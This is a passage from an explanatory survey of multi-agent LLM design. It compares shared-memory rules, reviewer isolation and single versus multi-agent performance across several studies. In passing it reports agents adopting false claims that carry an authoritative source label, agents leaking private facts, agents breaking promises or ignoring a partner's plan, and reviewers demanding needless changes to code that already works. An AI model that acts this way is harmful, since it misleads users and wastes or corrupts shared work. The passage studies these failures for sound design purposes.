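The Li, Wang experiment also compared rules for what may enter the shared store. When agents kept everything private, the reader could not answer. When they shared everything, the reader gave the false value in 32 to 47 percent of tests. A rule that admitted only uncontradicted claims from authoritative types of source cut this to 6 to 9 percent, and the reader answered correctly in 58 to 65 percent of the scenarios that had a true answer. But the rule relied on the source's label. When a paraphrase of a false claim carried the label of an official register, the reader adopted it in 70 percent of scenarios.

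These three experiments measured facts gathered, privacy violations, false answers and quality of work, but not role bleed. A reviewer that had started to write like the drafter could therefore have scored well on every measure.

### A partition for the water report

In the water case, the reviewer needs the evidence behind the draft but not the drafter's opinion of it. A suitable design would divide the team's memory into four parts:

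| Part | Who writes it | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | Researcher | Read |
| Draft | Drafter | Read |
| Drafter's working notes | Drafter | Nothing |
| Review comments | Reviewer | Read and write |

This resembles the workspace in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), which stores settings, finished code and its versions but never transcripts, reasoning or logs of tool calls. The drafter can read the facts but not add to them, because it could otherwise post its own sentence about leakage and the reviewer might count that as confirmation.

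The researcher would write one entry per finding, with a quotation from the source:

> Leakage is 27 percent by the regulator's count, which includes customers' pipes, and 18 percent by the company's count, which leaves them out. There was one high nitrate reading at a well, but it has no second source and the question is still open.

The two leakage figures need different names. If both entries were called "leakage", software that treats the newer fact as a replacement would mark the older one as outdated, although each is correct under its own definition.

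A reviewer that searches for "leakage" will probably not retrieve the nitrate entry, so the brief should tell the reviewer to list every open entry at the start and again before it finishes. The researcher also has to record the nitrate reading when it appears, before knowing whether it matters.

The software should block the reviewer from reading the drafter's notes, because asking the reviewer to ignore them would probably not be enough. In one part of *PiSAs*, an agent passed on 18.0 percent of the facts it should have kept out of a scheduling decision. Marking the private details as sensitive lowered that only to 16.5 percent, while supplying a version of each fact without the private detail lowered it to 4.9 percent. The lead agent must not copy the notes into its brief either.

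With the partition, if the drafter left something out for a good reason but explained it only in its notes, the reviewer may object to a decision it cannot understand. A short public list of the drafter's decisions would help, but it would again let the drafter present its choices in its own words. The reviewer still reads the draft, including its brochure prose, but the partition keeps out the drafter's commentary, such as a remark that the leakage question is settled. Researchers could measure whether that is enough by adding this design to the planted-error test, alongside the transcript and summary versions.

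## Conflicting decisions when agents do not see each other's work

A shared store of facts tells agents what their partners found. Agents writing parts of the same product also need to know what their partners chose, and many of those choices appear only in the work itself. Suppose the lead agent splits the water report between two drafters, one for the supply chapter and one for the price chapter. Both read the researcher's entry with the two leakage figures. The supply drafter uses the regulator's 27 percent. The price drafter takes its costs from the company's accounts, so it also uses the company's 18 percent. If the city treats 100 million liters a day, the supply chapter has 27 million leaking while the price chapter has customers paying for the loss of 18 million, so the report contradicts itself even though each chapter is accurate.

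### Cognition's argument

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) makes the best-known case against dividing work this way. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, a lead agent has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The lead asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The background comes back looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird moves nothing like the original, so the lead has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding of the task.

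Yan thinks sending each subagent the user's original request is not enough to prevent conflicting decisions. In real use, the request usually develops over several messages, and the lead agent may have opened files before deciding how to split the work. Any of those details can change how a subagent should understand its part. He therefore proposes the principle "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages."

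Two subagents forked with the lead's full history satisfy Yan's principle about sharing context, and both know that the user wants Flappy Bird. But they work at the same time and can't see each other's drawings, so the bird and the background may have completely different visual styles. Nobody specified a style, so each subagent chooses one as it draws. Yan's other principle covers this case: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

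Yan concludes that developers should by default rule out any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that follows both is a single agent that does the parts one after another, so it has already drawn the bird when it starts on the background. If the history outgrows the context window, a separate model can compact it. Cognition trained a small model to do this, though Yan says compaction is hard to get right.

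The Flappy Bird case is imaginary, and the post contains no measurements. Its real example is coding tools from 2024, in which a large model described a change in words and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often misread the description when it was slightly ambiguous. Developers now more often let one model decide on the change and make it.

### Accurate parts that do not fit

When a summary omits the nitrate reading or softens a requirement into advice, someone can restore the right version from the original record. A conflict between decisions cannot be fixed this way, because no record specifies which leakage figure the two chapters should share. Someone has to choose, and longer reports from the drafters would not settle the question. The lead agent can notice the conflict when it combines the chapters, but by then one drafter has built a calculation on the figure that has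 to be replaced.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such parts fail to fit together in programming. Its 652 tasks cover 12 open-source libraries, and each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. A joint solution exists for each pair of features, but in 77.3 percent of the tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, though it can message its partner at any time. When both finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

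Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so the pairs did not lack resources. But the researchers did not equalize tokens. They also chose features that were likely to collide, so the result does not show how often conflicts arise in ordinary projects.

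Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not reliably change the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits did not overlap, but the result still failed. Similarly, the drafters of the water report could agree on who writes which chapter and still use different leakage figures.

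Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly announced its plan and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26 percent the agents failed to exchange information or answer questions. So about three-quarters of these failures had causes other than missing information, and sharing more text might not have prevented them.

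In the rare successful exchanges, agents named files and line numbers, and both confirmed who would do what. When an agent sent a plan in its opening message, the two sets of changes conflicted in 29.4 percent of runs, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. This is a correlation, and agents that plan early may also be better in other ways.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Each added agent presumably brought another feature, which would lower the rate even without any conflict. If every feature had the same independent chance of passing, the two-agent result would imply success rates of about 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. The observed rates were 10 to 17 points lower, and coordination problems may explain the difference.

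### Reading tasks and writing tasks

Anthropic described its research system the day after Yan's post appeared. The system's gains came from a task in which the subagents only read. Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It gave most coding as an example, because coding has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel. Yan later noted that the two companies had reached similar conclusions, including that read-only agents are the place to start.

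Reading agents make unstated decisions too. One researcher may look up leakage for 2024 and another for 2025, and each may define leakage differently. But no other work depends on their reports yet, so the lead can compare them and ask for another search. A writing agent's decisions are spread through the text or code it produces, and later parts build on them. This dependence probably explains more of the difference between reading and writing agents than any special difficulty in writing itself.

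A brief can also settle a reader's decisions more easily than a drafter's. In the leakage search, the instruction "Give the year and say what the figure counts" covers most of what could go wrong. A brief for a chapter would have to specify the figure, audience, units, order of topics and tone, and the drafter would still face choices the lead had not foreseen.

### What Cognition changed in 2026

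Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that a narrower class of designs now works at Cognition. He still advises sharing as much context as possible and still holds that actions contain unstated decisions. He also still objects to groups of agents that write in parallel, which he says few developers have adopted, and he calls free-form networks of negotiating agents mostly a distraction. He replaced his general rule against multi-agent designs with the rule that one agent makes the changes while the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions."

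In the simplest of these designs, Devin writes code and a separate agent reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58 percent of them are severe. Yan reports that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which is the opposite of his 2025 principle. Devin has the user's request in its context, so it then decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Otherwise, the two agents could loop endlessly or do work the user never wanted.

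In another design, Cognition gives the writing agent a "smart friend", a stronger model that it can consult on difficult problems. The writing agent sends a full copy of its conversation, because an adviser that sees only part of the history may give advice that doesn't fit. It asks a broad question, such as what it should do next. If the writing agent has not opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again instead of guessing. Cognition's own small model, SWE-1.5, was too weak for the writing role because it could not judge when to consult the adviser or what to ask. Pairs of leading models from different companies did better, with each model handling what it does best.

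In the most ambitious design, a manager splits a large project among several copies of Devin. Cognition had to correct several habits. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had barely read, and they assumed that the other agents knew what they knew. Agents also didn't tell each other about discoveries important to the others' work unless the developers had arranged for that.

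These copies of Devin write code, which seems to conflict with the rule that only one agent writes. The rule may hold within each piece of the project, with a single agent responsible for all the changes there, but Yan does not explain how the manager prevents conflicts between pieces. He also lists as an open problem what to do when one agent discovers something that should change the other agents' work.

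All of this is one company's experience with a product it sells. The figure of two bugs per review, for example, does not show that a reviewer with a clean context finds more bugs than one that has read the coding agent's history.

### A reviewer that did not make the choices

The best argument for isolating a reviewer, made in UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents*, is that an agent that did not choose the design can criticize it without contradicting its own work. An agent reviewing its own change still has the reasons for each choice in its context, and the easiest way to continue is to agree with them. Yan adds that a reviewer without the user's instructions can question the choices that follow from them. If the user asked for an insecure method, the coding agent may treat the choice as settled, while the reviewer sees only insecure code. A short context may also make the reviewer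 more accurate.

According to the slides, a fresh context helps only if the reviewer also gets a limited task and selected evidence, because an agent that sees the same account and does the same work will rarely find anything new. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes one such system, Kleene, used at the company GA technologies. Kleene starts three types of reviewers without the main agent's history and gives each different evidence: the source code alone, outside reference material, or the project's written rules. Before reporting a problem, a reviewer must ask whether it could cause a fault or future trouble, whether it affects others who write similar code, and whether the grounds would persuade the developer.

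For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs per condition. The table gives the share of planted errors found, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high.

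| What the reviewer read | Errors found | Reports that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The full history of producing it | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The original request and the finished work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The full history and its own first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer clearly beat an agent that reviewed its work again in the same session. It did not reliably beat an agent that reviewed its work once, and its lead over the reviewer that also had the original request narrowly missed statistical significance. Song claimed all three advantages in the first version of the paper, but withdrew two after checking his records because they depended largely on the first run. He also excluded one run of the single self-review. In that run, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that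 had written the results file, so he could not confirm that they came from the model.

Even the narrower result is uncertain. The reviewers with a fresh context wrote in English and the others in Korean, and the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. Every reviewer missed more than 70 percent of the errors. The study supports the modest recommendation that a developer who wants another review should start a new session for it, but it does not show that reading the writer's history makes a single review worse.

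Tsui (2026), which Song also cites, found that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text presented as someone else's. The average gap was 64.5 percent. If that holds for newer models, relabeling the drafter's text as a partner's could provide part of the benefit of a fresh session.

A fresh reviewer is limited by what it can look up. Song had several fresh sessions review his own paper. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that disagreed with the results. A later one found that 7 of the 15 references had made-up or wrong author names, which the earlier session had missed. The water reviewer could notice that two chapters use different leakage figures, but it would need the regulator's report to find out that both chapters had misquoted it.

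Reviewing agents can also make code worse, since they sometimes demand changes to code that already meets the requirements. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) proposes judging a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, with separate counts of what the review fixed and what it broke. By that standard, a reviewer that reports fewer false problems may be more useful than its F1 suggests. Song's fresh reviewer had its largest lead over a single self-review in avoiding false reports.

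### One agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and groups had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of turns, so each member of a group had fewer turns than a single agent. The groups had a central coordinator, direct contact between members, both, or no contact. The table shows the single agent's average score and how far the groups' averages were above or below it, as a percentage of that score.

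| Task | One agent | Groups, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Software problems | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which used the command line, groups with a coordinator scored 19 percent lower than the single agent, and groups whose agents had no contact with each other scored 2 percent higher.

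The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could study news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a series of steps that must be done in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object in three turns. A group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the first two jobs took very little work. Kim and colleagues rate the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, so the difference seems to come from how the steps depend on one another.

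The Minecraft groups lost mainly because coordination used up their turns, so a group can do badly on linked steps even without the conflicting choices Yan describes. The software result is closer to his case, but it rests on 20 problems per configuration. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks, which would make groups less useful as models improve. The budgets were only roughly equal, since the researchers report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent.

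*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compared a single agent with groups of agents on multi-step questions, holding thinking tokens equal, and found modest differences. With up to 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, compared with 38.8 percent for a group that debated and 37.9 percent for a group that divided the question into successive steps. With 10,000 tokens, the debating group nearly caught up, scoring 42.0 percent to the single agent's 42.6, while the step-by-step group scored 38.7.

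The errors may partly explain why. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the step-by-step group wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In the 124, the group explored more people and places than the single agent but drifted from the conditions in the question. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final response. In the 72, the wider search helped. Corrupting the context gave the group an advantage only when the damage was severe. The group did clearly better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the words in the context with random ones. It still did worse when they added irrelevant sentences, which are closer to the clutter in a long transcript.

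These questions had short answers and required no tools, so no agent had to fit its work to a partner's. CooperBench tests whether agents can do that, but it does not equalize token use. A comparison that equalized token use and had several agents write parts of one document would be more informative than either.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a classification of failures, from more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3 percent of the failures in MAST to misalignment between agents, which *ToMAS* (2026) defines as failures to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. But in the largest part of this category, agents' actions do not match their own reasoning. Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) puts this part at 13.2 percent of all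 failures. Withheld information accounts for only 0.8 percent, and ignored input from another agent for 1.9 percent.

### How much context to share

How much context an agent should receive depends on its task. An agent that continues or advises on a piece of work needs to know the decisions behind it, while an agent that checks the work may do better without knowing them. The evidence for the table below ranges from controlled experiments to one company's experience.

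| Kind of task | What to share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching separate sources | A detailed brief, then a report back | Large gains in financial analysis and mixed results in web research (Kim and colleagues) |
| Steps that each depend on the last | Everything, by keeping one agent | Groups scored 39 to 70 percent lower in Minecraft planning (Kim and colleagues) |
| Writing parts that must fit together | Everything, by keeping one writer; otherwise, agree on exact boundaries and shared choices before starting | Pairs succeeded about half as often as one agent, and messages did not reliably help (Khatua and colleagues) |
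| Taking over unfinished work | The full transcript, or a summary for a strong model | Both saved steps, but two of three models solved more with the transcript (KC and Budathoki's coding handoffs) |
| Reviewing finished work | The work, its sources and the rules, without the writer's history | Better than a repeat review in the same session, with no clear gain over a single self-review (Song) |
| Advising the agent that writes | A copy of its whole conversation | Cognition's experience, without measurements (Yan) |
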